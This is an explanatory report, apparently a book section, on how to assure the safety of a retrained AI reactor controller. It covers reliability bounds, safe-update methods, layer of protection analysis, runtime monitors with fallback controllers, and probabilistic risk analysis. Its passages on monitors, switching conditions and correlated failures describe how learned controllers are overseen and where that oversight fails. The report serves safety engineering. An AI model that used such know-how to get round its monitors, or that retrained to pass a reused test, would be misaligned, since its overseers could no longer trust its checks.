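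If the old reactor controller fails once in 10,000 batches and the engineers are 99% sure that the retrained one is no worse, the upper bound on the retrained controller's failure probability per batch is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt about the update, so even a perfect old controller would only lower the bound to 0.0100.

This bound applies before anyone has tested the new version. Even a short test lowers it substantially, because a controller that fails every time would be exposed at once. With the same beliefs, ten failure-free batches reduce the bound to about 4.5 in 10,000, and 500 reduce it to 1.07 in 10,000. It never falls below 1 in 10,000, because the engineers claimed only that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues get lower figures when the assessor can give some probability that the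 old system is free of faults, but that probability is hard to justify for a learned controller.

If the controller is retrained weekly, each version runs for only ten batches before it is replaced, so uncertainty about the controller returns to its initial level every week. If each of the 52 updates in a year independently has a 1% chance of making the controller worse, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will.

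It is also unclear where the 99% would come from. Salako and colleagues list several grounds for believing that a change did no harm. The strongest is adding an independent safety monitor, because the new system should then fail only where the old one also failed. Fixing a known fault is a weaker ground, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Retraining resembles neither, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that an overall improvement can hide failures in cases the previous version handled. It recommends running the same regression tests on each version.

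The company could instead look at its own history of updates. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini gave for development methods, 52 harmless updates in a row would justify 53/54, or 98%, confidence that the next will be harmless. But the company would have to know that the 52 updates were harmless, and ten batches are too few to distinguish a controller that fails once in 5,000 batches from one that fails once in 10,000.

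Using the beliefs held about an old system as the starting point for a new one is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, reusing the old beliefs gives an expected failure probability of 9 in a million after 100,000 failure-free demands, while the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs is 26 in a million. This happens because an improvement may turn a terrible system into a mediocre one, which is much more likely to pass the test.

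A better old record can also make the new version harder to approve. Salako and colleagues calculated how confident an assessor could be that a new system fails less than once in 100 million runs. In one version of the calculation, confidence peaked when the old system had completed about 460 million runs without failure, and further failure-free runs lowered it. This happens because the assessor allows for the possibility that the old system was nearly perfect and the new one is not, and a longer failure-free record makes it more plausible that the old system was nearly perfect.

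The same method applies when the environment changes but the controller doesn't. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has operated through a winter and is about to start its first summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter's driving and 9% of the summer's, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car will be no less safe in summer. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. That equivalence needs checking, because they report 90% confidence after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, whereas Salako and colleagues' formula gives 85% for the same beliefs. They leave software updates to future work. At the reactor, summer is the harder season because the cooling water is warmer, so good performance in winter gives no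 reason to expect the same in summer.

### Approving every version

The most direct response is to freeze each version and approve it before use. The time this takes depends on where the evidence comes from. A week is far too short to collect enough evidence at the plant, but 150,000 simulated batches take only 42 hours, which fits into a weekly schedule.

Each additional approval test is another chance to accept a version wrongly. A test at 95% confidence lets through 5% of the versions that are exactly at the limit. If all 52 candidates in a year were that bad, there would be a 93% chance of accepting at least one. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes more generally that a bound for one round of updating is not a lifetime guarantee, and that repeated selection needs its own control of errors. To keep the chance of any wrong acceptance in a year to 5%, the company has to limit the error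 rate of each weekly test to about 0.1%. That takes about 350,000 simulated batches, or four days of computing, instead of 150,000 batches.

The test batches should also be new each time. If the developers retrain until the controller passes the same 350,000 batches, they are partly training it to pass that test.

The simulator's error is a bigger obstacle than computing time, because more computers would shorten the four days. That error can also change with each version of the controller. For example, a controller that has learned to run the reactor hotter takes it into conditions where nobody has compared the simulator with the plant.

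According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a changed component that still keeps its agreed interface may need only local checks. This could suit a plant where one network estimates the thickness of the deposits and a conventional controller uses the estimate. If a new network's error stays within what the controller was designed to tolerate, engineers can keep the existing evidence for the controller. This approach does not help when a single network both estimates the thickness and controls the plant.

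The company has to record which controller and which conditions produced each piece of evidence, because a stored result such as "below 6 in 1,000" is useless if nobody knows which weights it refers to. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) explains that statistical validity belongs to an experiment, not to the number stored from it. IET recommends configuration control over data and algorithm development as well as over hardware and software.

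Freezing the controller also gives up some of what the company paid for. The controller no longer adapts to deposits during the week, even though the plant keeps changing.

### Limits on what may change

Engineers can instead approve a range of controllers once and let the program switch among them. In the simplest case, Diemert and Weber's Type I adaptation, every option is always safe. In Type II, before each switch, the system has to add evidence to its safety argument showing that the conditions for the chosen option hold. For the reactor, a lower gain might be acceptable only while the cooling water is below 15 °C, so the approval would be only as reliable as the water thermometer.

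Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to neural networks in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They look for a region around the current weights in which every network meets a stated requirement. Updates can then come from any method. If an update would move the weights outside the region, the program uses the nearest point inside instead. For a controller with a single gain, this would mean showing that every value from 2 to 3 meets the requirement and replacing a proposed 3.4 with 3.

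For a network, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. The program feeds these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range that is certain to contain the output of every network in the box. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. An optimisation program enlarges the box while checking that the worst output still meets the requirement.

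The ranges grow too wide as they pass through the layers, as they do in reachable-set calculations, so in deep networks the method may leave the early layers almost no room to change. To preserve several tasks, an update must stay where all their boxes overlap, so the room for learning tends to shrink with each new recipe. The guarantee also covers only the old recipes, and a retrained controller that stays inside the box may still handle the new one badly.

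Since nobody can test every possible batch, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add an allowance for a finite sample. If *r* is the worst failure rate that any network in the box could have on *N* test cases, then with confidence 1 − β the true rate is at most

*r* + √(ln(1/β) / (2*N*))

For the reactor, with *r* = 0 and 95% confidence, bringing the second term down to one in 50,000 takes 3.7 billion batches. The inequality suits requirements such as "at least 90% accuracy", and the paper's experiments, on images of digits and animals and on hate speech, are of that kind. For rare failures the company should use the 3/*n* rule. If the range calculation shows that no network in the box fails in any of 150,000 fresh batches, the target holds for every network in the box. But the calculation would have to follow the reactor through each whole batch, and the ranges widen at every step.

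A limit on how fast the gain changes is easier to impose. If the gain can rise by at most 1% a day, it takes at least 70 days to double, which gives the staff time to notice. But it can still drift to any value, and slow drift was enough to make Rohrs's loop unstable, so the limit protects the reactor only if somebody checks the gain and can put it back.

### Learning with a stated failure probability

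Some learning methods come with a guarantee that covers the learning process. The best known is SafeOpt, an algorithm published in 2015 that searches for a machine's best setting while trying only settings that the evidence so far suggests are safe. Engineers have used it to tune controllers and robots.

Suppose the reactor's program may adjust one setting *x*, the baseline coolant flow. Let *f*(*x*) be the gap between the batch's peak temperature and the trip limit, and let the company require a gap of at least 5 °C. The program doesn't know *f*. It starts from a few settings that engineers know to be safe, runs a batch, measures the gap and fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process. For every setting, the model gives a best estimate μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*), which is small near the settings already tried and larger further away. The program may try a setting if

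μ(*x*) − β × σ(*x*) ≥ 5 °C

The choice of β decides everything. If the estimate is 12 °C and σ is 2.5 °C, then β = 2 gives 7 °C and permits the trial, while β = 3 gives 4.5 °C and forbids it. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out values of β for which the lower limit holds at all settings and all steps with probability at least 1 − δ. One of them is

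β = *B* + (*R*/√*v*) × √(2 ln(det(*I* + *K*/*v*) / δ))

Here *R* bounds the measurement noise, *v* is the noise variance assumed in the model, *I* is the identity matrix, and *K* is the matrix of similarities between the settings tried so far. *B* is an upper limit on the norm of *f*, which measures how large *f* is and how sharply it varies.

The probability δ covers the whole search and is not a rate per hour. With δ = 0.01, up to one search in a hundred may try an unsafe setting. If the search takes a year and each unsafe trial counts as a failure, that uses up the company's entire allowance of one failure in a hundred years. A much smaller δ seems to require little extra caution, because δ appears only inside a logarithm and a square root. Before the first measurement, with *R* = √*v*, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the second term of β only from 3.0 to 5.3.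 The claim's credibility must therefore rest on the assumptions, since so little extra caution makes it 10,000 times stronger.

The assumption about *B* is the weakest. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable limit on the norm from what they know about a machine. A chemist may know the reactor's heat capacity and reaction rate and still not know what *B* should be. If *B* is too low, the program tries unsafe settings, which happened often in their numerical experiments. They also report that every implementation they know of replaces the formula with a rule of thumb, usually β = 2, and so loses the guarantee.

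Estimating the norm from data is risky because the norm of the fitted curve tends to be too small. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes an estimate that deliberately errs on the high side, and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Such an estimate still depends on untried settings resembling tried ones in some respect, and they do not near thermal runaway.

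Fiedler and his co-authors prefer to do without the norm. Their alternative needs a limit *E* on the measurement error and a limit *L* on how fast the gap can change with the setting. After measuring a gap *y* at setting *x*, the program knows that at any other setting *x*′

*f*(*x*′) ≥ *y* − *E* − *L* × |*x*′ − *x*|

If the measured gap is 12 °C at a flow of 10 units, with *E* = 1 °C and *L* = 3 °C per unit, the program may reduce the flow to 8 units, where the gap is at least 5 °C. Engineers can discuss these quantities, and may be able to get *L* from physics or a good simulator. But if the gap really shrinks by 8 °C per unit once the mixture gets hot, using two units less coolant will shrink it by 16 °C, and the batch will trip.

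Both methods assume that *f* stays the same. If deposits reduce the gap by 1 °C a month, a measurement from six months ago overstates it by 6 °C, which is more than the required reserve. Collecting more data makes this worse, because σ shrinks and the program treats an out-of-date curve as more certain. These methods therefore suit a short tuning campaign on a freshly cleaned reactor much better than continuous learning.

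### A failure rate that changes over time

An analyst can also drop the constant rate and state how fast it may change. Suppose the engineers can defend the claim that the failure rate grows by at most a fraction *g* per week. If the rate is λ today, it was at least λe^(−*gs*) *s* weeks ago, and over a very long record these rates add up to at least λ/*g*. A record without failures limits that total to about 3 at 95% confidence, so

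λ ≤ 3*g*

At 1% growth per week, the bound is 0.03 failures per week, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. This is 18 times the SIL 1 limit, and a longer record can't lower it, because old weeks count for less and less. To meet even the SIL 1 limit, the engineers would have to show that the failure rate grows by no more than about 3% a year. The rate is too small to measure, so they can't observe its growth. They would have to argue from the plant's physics and the limits on the controller's parameters, which they can't do if an update can change the rate overnight.

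In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) try to track the change as it happens. Their model treats the risks from an AI system's data, hardware and algorithms as hidden quantities that change slowly. A program predicts how the system and its surroundings will behave, and revises its estimate of these risks when the prediction is wrong. They prove several guarantees under stated assumptions, but acknowledge that behaviour alone may not show which of the three sources is responsible. Rare failures pose a more basic problem. If a retrained controller would mishandle a contaminated ingredient but no contaminated delivery has arrived, nothing unexpected happens and the estimate may barely change.

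### Medical devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe FDA guidelines as permitting pre-planned model updates only if the manufacturer can show beforehand that they are safe. The manufacturer writes a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the tests each one must pass and the possible effects on patients. Changes that stay within an authorised plan need no new application.

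Littlewood and colleagues point out that an older FDA procedure lets a manufacturer get simplified approval for a new device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law similarly requires that a change leave safety at least as good as before. Both rules rely on the belief that the new system is no worse than the old one, but neither requires anyone to state how confident they are in that belief. That confidence largely determined the bound for the retrained reactor controller.

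Aviation regulators have focused on models that no longer change. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguished "learned" AI, which is fixed when it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The European regulator, EASA, limited its 2024 guidance to models that developers train and freeze before approval.

A change plan in the FDA's style could work for a reactor controller that the company retrains every few months. It might allow new data from existing recipes, forbid new inputs, and require each version to pass a fresh set of simulated batches. The regulator would then approve a procedure instead of a controller, and would need to know how often that procedure lets a bad version through.

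## Moving the safety claim from the controller to an independent safety system

The regulator needs the controller's failure rate only if someone's safety depends on the controller. Companies usually try to design their plants so that it doesn't. They assume the controller will eventually fail and rely on a conventional safety trip to prevent accidents. Engineers can build the trip from parts with known failure rates and check it against a short specification.

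Winther and Fredriksen defend this approach in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025). They argue that the restrictions needed to make an AI system safe also limit its performance, which is usually why companies want AI. In their example, a car's cruise control uses AI to drive smoothly, while a separate collision-avoidance function prevents accidents using radar or lidar and simple rules. If the AI behaves oddly, this function has to act more often. They call that a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, so the evidence for the AI can be much less rigorous.

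The two problems are harder to separate at the reactor because every failure of the learned controller places a demand on the safety trip. The trip fails on some fraction of demands, so the vessel bursts more often if the controller is less reliable.

### Confinement in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry already relies on separate shutdown systems, and Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, considers what it would take to use AI alongside them. He begins with a chemical plant where a learned controller managed the level of a tank that was unsuitable for a conventional controller, and worked perfectly once trained. He argues that before a nuclear plant could use such a controller, engineers would have to limit its inputs and outputs so that they could test it for exactly the job it has to do.

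Bye then applies Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. Confinement and testing deal with what can go wrong and how likely it is, and backup safety systems deal with the consequences, so the safety claim can rest on the traditional systems instead of the AI.

The reactor's controller is already well confined. It has three inputs and one output, and it cannot change the recipe or switch off the trip. These limits reduce the number of things that can go wrong, but mishandling one coolant valve is enough to cause a runaway. Testing can measure failure rates only down to a certain level. Bye contrasts AI that is right 94% of the time with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear control requires. The safety claim therefore rests mostly on the backup systems.

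He does not settle when a system counts as confined, or whether hidden links could cause common-cause failures that nobody has thought of. Maintenance is one possible link. Suppose the trip itself uses no AI, but the company uses AI to schedule its tests, and an error leaves the valve untested for three years instead of one. The valve's PFD then triples, from 0.005 to 0.015.

### Layer of protection analysis

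Companies often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the method behind Chambers's collision estimate for the guided vehicle, to calculate how dependable a trip must be. Dow and other chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, some of them to reduce the number of accidents that needed a full risk analysis. In Britain it became the recommended method for fuel depots after an overfilled petrol tank caused an explosion at Buncefield in 2005.

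An analyst picks one accident, lists the events that could start it, and estimates how often each happens. The analyst multiplies each frequency by the probability of every other condition the accident needs, such as a person standing nearby, and by the PFD of every protective layer that would have to fail. The sum of these results is the accident frequency. If it exceeds the tolerable frequency, the tolerable frequency divided by the calculated one gives the highest PFD an additional layer may have.

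Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through a tank like the one at Buncefield, with a target of one explosion in ten million years. Five events could overfill it. In one of them, the staff open the valves to the wrong tank, which they do once in 200 transfers, or 0.25 times a year with 50 transfers. An explosion also requires ignition (probability 0.8) and calm weather (0.03), and three layers with a PFD of 0.1 each have to fail. These are an alarm, a check by a second operator and an automatic trip. The frequency is

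0.25 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year

On its own, this event requires a further safety system with a PFD of 0.017 (SIL 1). The five events together cause 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ explosions a year and require a PFD of 0.0046 (SIL 2). Chambers has often seen companies analyse only a single event, which can leave them with too little protection. Another of the five events is a sticking level gauge, and the analysis gives the alarm no credit against it because the alarm relies on the same gauge.

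For the reactor, with its 10% occupancy and its limit of one fatal accident in 100,000 years, a controller that lets the temperature reach the trip limit 0.1 times a year requires

0.1 × 0.1 × PFD ≤ 0.00001

This gives the earlier limit of one trip failure in 1,000 demands. If the controller fails once a year, the limit is one in 10,000. The table also shows how many failure-free batches the company would need to support each failure rate with 95% confidence.

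| Controller failures | Highest PFD for the trip | SIL | Failure-free batches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 0.01 | 1 | 150,000 (300 years) |
| Once in ten years | 0.001 | 2 | 15,000 (30 years) |
| Once a year | 0.0001 | 3 | 1,500 (3 years) |

Making the trip ten times more dependable cuts the evidence needed about the controller tenfold. This is the main reason to move the safety claim, because the company can buy a better trip but cannot accumulate 300 years of experience with the controller. If it installs a second sensor and a second valve, and the duplicate parts fail independently, the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) falls from 0.008 to about 0.0003.

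If the controller fails more than once a year, the trip no longer counts as low-demand, and PFH becomes the proper measure. The company tolerates one burst vessel in 10,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is also in the SIL 3 band.

The company still has to know which row of the table applies. If it designs the trip for one controller failure in ten years and the controller fails every year, the risk of a fatal accident is ten times the tolerable level, even if the trip passes all its tests. The company also has to count demands from other causes. If a failed coolant pump and a wrongly loaded ingredient each bring the reactor to the limit once in ten years, as the controller does, the total is 0.3 demands a year on the trip. The trip then needs a PFD of 0.00033, which is SIL 3 rather than SIL 2.

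### What IEC 61511 lets a company assume

Companies seldom measure how often each control loop fails, so IEC 61511 limits the failure rate they may assume. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the American committee that works on the standard, explains the rule in a podcast. When the failure of an ordinary control system is the starting event, analysts may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in eleven years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year. Anyone who assumes a lower rate is claiming SIL 1 performance or better and has to design the controller by the rules for safety systems. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British regulator, uses the same threshold.

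An ordinary control system may count as a protective layer when something else starts the accident, but with a risk reduction factor of at most 10. Kenexis gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the flow drops, the control system turns the burner down to a small flame, which may avoid a full shutdown. The reactor's control system could similarly open the coolant valve fully at 92 °C. The company should not take credit for a function that the starting failure has disabled. IEC also allows at most two items from the ordinary control system in one accident sequence, including the starting event.

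Marszal considers 0.1 failures a year per loop very pessimistic for ordinary control loops. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten failures a year, and he doubts that plants see that many. Industry accepts the figure partly because it leaves room for human error. Many plants let staff change an ordinary control loop without a formal review, and an operator may switch a loop to manual and leave it there.

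None of this justifies using 0.1 for a learned controller. The figure is conservative for ordinary loops because their hardware usually fails less often. A learned controller uses the same kinds of sensors and valves, but it can also fail because of what it has learned. Even with perfect hardware, the frozen controller that could not handle contaminated ingredients in warm weather failed 0.3 times a year, and the one that ran the reactor at 95 °C failed about three times a year. IEC's limit stops companies from claiming a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, but it doesn't show that a particular controller achieves that rate. Company standards apply 0.1 to every loop without examining it, which is reasonable for thousands of familiar loops but not for a new kind.

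One failure a year would be a safer starting assumption, unless tests suggest something worse. The company can check it cheaply, because the plant can log every demand on the trip and each one normally loses only a batch. After a year without a demand, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below three a year, and retraining the controller restarts the count.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

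Every trip ruins a batch. Run-time assurance adds a less disruptive layer that acts before the trip. A monitor checks the plant and switches control to a simpler, verified controller when the learned controller brings the plant too close to danger. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running.

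The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe. The states where this is possible form the recovery region, and *Certified Control* (2021) uses the region's boundary as the switching condition. Because the monitor checks the plant only at intervals, it also has to look ahead. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) has it switch if the plant could leave the safe region before the next update. With a learned controller, the monitor has to allow for the worst command the controller might give in that time.

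Suppose the reactor's monitor checks the temperature every 10 seconds, the coolant valve takes 20 seconds to open, and the jacket takes another 60 seconds to cool the mixture. The mixture then keeps warming for up to *t* = 1.5 minutes after it crosses the boundary. If it warms about 10% faster with every degree, and is now warming at *r* degrees a minute, the temperature rises by a further

Δ*T* = −10 × ln(1 − 0.1 × *r* × *t*)

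At 2 °C a minute, the rise is 3.6 °C, so the boundary must be at 96.4 °C or lower to keep the reactor below its trip limit of 100 °C. At 6 °C a minute, the rise is 23 °C and the boundary must be at 77 °C. Above about 6.7 °C a minute, the mixture runs away before the coolant takes effect. A monitor with a fixed threshold of 95 °C would keep the slow batch below the limit but not the fast one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests calculating the reachable states during operation, within the available computing time, and basing the decision on them.

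Designers differ over how much they need to prove about the simple controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies it thoroughly in advance. Another assumes nothing about it and keeps the most recently computed safe trajectory as a fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) also replaces advance verification with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Like the reactor proofs, this result depends on how well the model matches the real machine.

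Winther and Fredriksen recommend the approach to companies that already have a working controller and want to add a learned one. The old controller becomes the fallback. If the plant also has an independent trip, the monitor and fallback serve mainly to avoid shutdowns. Without a trip, they carry the whole safety claim, and the company has to show three things:

1. The monitor notices the danger and hands over before the plant becomes unsafe.
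2. The old controller can keep the plant safe from that point.
3. Neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

The second claim is harder to support than it may seem. The old controller may have a good record from years of running the reactor at 85 °C, but as a fallback it would take over at 96 °C with the temperature still rising. Winther and Fredriksen consider the arrangement without a trip viable in many situations, depending on how fast the plant can change. They also point out that the learned controller could keep learning in either arrangement, because the argument treats it as a black box.

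A fallback can also make up for an unreliable controller. Suppose the learned controller fails once a year, and a monitor and fallback that the controller cannot disable catch nine in ten of those failures. Demands on the trip then fall to 0.1 a year, and it needs a PFD of 0.001 instead of 0.0001. This tenfold reduction is the most credit IEC allows if the monitor and fallback run on the ordinary control system.

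### When a working trip does not prevent the accident

A LOPA of the reactor assumes that the trip is independent of the controller, measures the right quantity and acts in time, and that the plant is safe once the trip has acted.

The trip has its own sensor, logic and valve, but independence requires more than separate parts. HSE says that systems may also share power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff. It warns that active measures such as injecting an inhibitor, which is how the reactor's trip works, depend heavily on such supplies. If one power cut stops both the coolant pump and the injection pump, the trip fails just when it is needed, and multiplying the separate probabilities of the demand and the failure greatly underestimates the chance of both happening together. The company could avoid this particular problem by driving the injection with stored gas pressure.

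Independence is harder to achieve when the protective system has to recognise people or objects. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, treat AI components as untrusted black boxes that something else must check during operation. They accept that the checker may need AI too, but want it to be different from the system it checks and demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating the reliability of an AI checker again requires measuring a learned system's failure rate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating learned components leaves them vulnerable to correlated faults, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

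The reactor's trip measures temperature, but the hazard also depends on how much of the ingredients is left to react. A batch at 100 °C may be nearly finished, or it may still contain most of its ingredients and be able to release far more heat. Engineers who chose the trip limit under the old controller would have been thinking of the batches that controller produced.

Suppose in those batches, overheating happened late, when about 30% of the ingredients were left, and the mixture was warming at 12 °C a minute as it passed 100 °C. The injection takes half a minute to stop the reaction, and the vessel bursts at 130 °C. By the formula above, the trip prevents the burst if the mixture is warming at less than about 19 °C a minute. The learned controller runs hot from the start, so a batch that overheats may still have 60% of its ingredients left. The reaction then gives off about twice as much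 heat and the mixture warms at 24 °C a minute or more, so the vessel bursts even though every part of the trip works. The PFD of 0.008 excludes this case because it counts only random hardware faults.

The controller that keeps the reactor at 95 °C places about three demands a year on the trip. The original trip develops a dangerous fault about once in 65 years, and because demands are so frequent, the next one will probably arrive before the annual test finds the fault. Even if the injection always acted fast enough, the vessel would burst about once in 95 years, but the company tolerates only one burst in 10,000 years.

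A monitor and fallback would also have less margin at higher temperatures. At 95 °C, the fallback can keep the reactor below the trip limit only if the mixture is warming at less than 2.6 °C a minute, compared with 5.2 °C a minute at 85 °C. HSE requires adequate margins between normal operation and the trip setting. The company should therefore make a rule such as "stay below 90 °C" part of its safety argument and enforce it outside the learned controller.

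Once the inhibitor has stopped the reaction, the reactor is safe and the company has lost one batch. Many other machines have no equivalent safe state.

### An aircraft cannot stop

If a learned controller fails in flight, another system has to keep flying the aircraft and land it. The Boeing 777 has this kind of arrangement with conventional software. According to *Certified Control*, its complex main controller flies the aircraft efficiently in a wide range of conditions, and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

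A fallback for a learned controller would have to be extremely dependable. Suppose it has to take over once in 1,000 flight hours, and the target is at most 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The fallback may then fail on no more than one takeover in a million, which is ten times stricter than the lowest figure IEC's draft allows for a single safety system. It also has to keep working for the rest of the flight. If five hours remain, its failure rate during that time has to be below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if every takeover succeeds.

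People are a much weaker fallback. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action on one demand in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptionally good training and alarms. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) treats the handover as a major hazard of automation, because it can come too late, be incomplete or catch the operator unprepared. At the American power station Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod led to a rapid rise in reactor power within about 40 seconds. Bye also asks whether people who have only monitored a plant for a long time can still step in.

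### Factory robots and ships

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, worked with the Japanese company Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025 to develop a safety architecture for AI-controlled industrial robots. The institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in different ways. The arm had learned to plan its movements by trial and error, which provided no safety guarantee, so the engineers surrounded the planner with protective, monitoring and checking measures that they call an AI Safety Envelope.

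Across 10,000 scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and the combination increased it more than any single measure. The arm completed fewer tasks, because the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have been safe without it. Fraunhofer IKS judged the loss of productivity acceptable.

These tests are a good way to compare designs, but 10,000 scenarios are too few to establish a low accident rate. Even if every one had ended safely, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 10,000 encounters. A robot that meets a worker 50 times a day, 250 days a year, could then still have almost four unsafe encounters a year. It would need another layer of protection, such as a conventional scanner that stops the arm when somebody comes too close.

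The envelope implements an architecture from TR 5469. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) describe a version for process plants in which a supervisor restricts the AI's outputs or switches to a backup that does little more than bring the plant to a safe state. They expect companies to put AI inside a safety function only rarely. Flehmig would have a human as the supervisor and would do any retraining and reverification offline before a new version replaces the old one.

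Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the Norwegian certification company DNV, argues in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) that an autonomous ship may misread its surroundings and choose a dangerous course, so the rest of the system has to notice and intervene. He suggests measures such as independent monitoring and fixed limits that the AI cannot cross. He adds that autonomous and remotely operated ships must already be able to reach a safe state when important functions fail. Stopping may be enough in open water, but a ship that stops in a busy strait can still drift aground or get in the way of another vessel, so its designers have to work out a different safe state for each part of the route.

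## Probabilistic risk analysis of a plant with a learned controller

Layer of protection analysis gives a sound answer only if the layers fail independently. When a controller and a trip share a sensor, a power supply or a technician, the analyst needs a model that includes what they share, which probabilistic risk analysis (PRA) can provide. The analyst lists the sequences of events that could end in an accident, then computes how often each would happen from the probabilities of the events in it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of PRA's two main diagrams, the event tree and the fault tree, on a complex engineered system.

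Classical PRA assumes that engineers can identify most failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption works for nuclear plants and spacecraft but fits general-purpose AI poorly. A reactor controller with three inputs and one valve is much closer to the nuclear case, although nobody can list in advance every batch it will mishandle.

### Event trees and fault trees

The analyst begins with the initiating events. At the batch reactor, these include a controller that lets the temperature reach the trip limit, a coolant pump that stops, and a worker who loads the wrong ingredient. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only the controller, at 0.1 failures a year, and assume the reactor has an improved trip with a PFD of 1 in 1,000.

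An event tree starts at the initiating event and branches forward wherever a safety measure may work or fail, or a circumstance may or may not hold. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path.

| Trip | Person within range | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (0.999) | Either | Lost batch | 0.0999 |
| Fails (0.001) | No (0.9) | Burst vessel, nobody hurt | 0.00009 |
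| Fails (0.001) | Yes (0.1) | Death | 0.00001 |

The last two rows add up to one burst vessel in 10,000 years, and the last row alone gives one death in 100,000 years. Both frequencies equal the company's limits, so any cause of a burst or death that the tree leaves out would put the plant over a limit.

A fault tree runs backward from an unwanted event to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur together, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the causes are independent. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, and the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. In the reactor's tree, an AND gate under "vessel bursts" joins "controller fails" and "trip fails". Under "trip fails", an OR gate joins the failure of both sensors, of the logic unit, and of both valves. The analyst can then read the minimal cut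 sets from the tree, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. One of them is failure of both the controller and the logic unit.

Maintenance records supply the failure rates for sensors and valves, but the controller's rate has to come from tests, simulation or a log of demands on the trip. A single box marked "controller fails, 0.1 a year" doesn't show the conditions under which it fails, so it is better to split the box into a trigger and a response. If 2% of batches, or ten a year, are unlike anything in the training data, and the controller mishandles one in 100 of those, that gives 0.1 failures a year. Mishandling one in 100,000 of the other 490 batches would add only about 0.005. When the company changes its supplier, the analyst can revise the 2% without changing the rest of the tree.

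### A sensor that blinds both systems

So far the trip has had its own temperature sensors. Now let the company save money by connecting the controller and the trip to a single one. Once in 1,000 years this sensor sticks at a low reading during a batch. The controller supplies too little coolant because the mixture seems cool, and the trip stays idle for the same reason. One event is now enough to burst the vessel:

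0.1 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.0011 per year

The total is eleven times both the previous figure and the limit. An analyst who treated the sensor as just another part of the trip would have missed this increase, because the sensor's failure both causes the demand on the trip and prevents the trip from responding.

The next table varies the controller's failure rate by a factor of 100. The limit is one burst in 10,000 years.

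| Controller failures | Bursts in 10,000 years, separate sensors | Bursts in 10,000 years, shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Once in ten years | 1 | 11 |
| Once a year | 10 | 20 |

With separate sensors, the risk rises in proportion to the controller's failure rate, whereas with a shared sensor, a hundredfold increase in that rate only doubles the risk. A company that doesn't know whether its controller fails once a year or once a century can therefore still be sure that it should separate the sensors first. It then has to estimate the controller's failure rate, because that rate determines whether the plant is acceptable.

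### Less obvious shared causes

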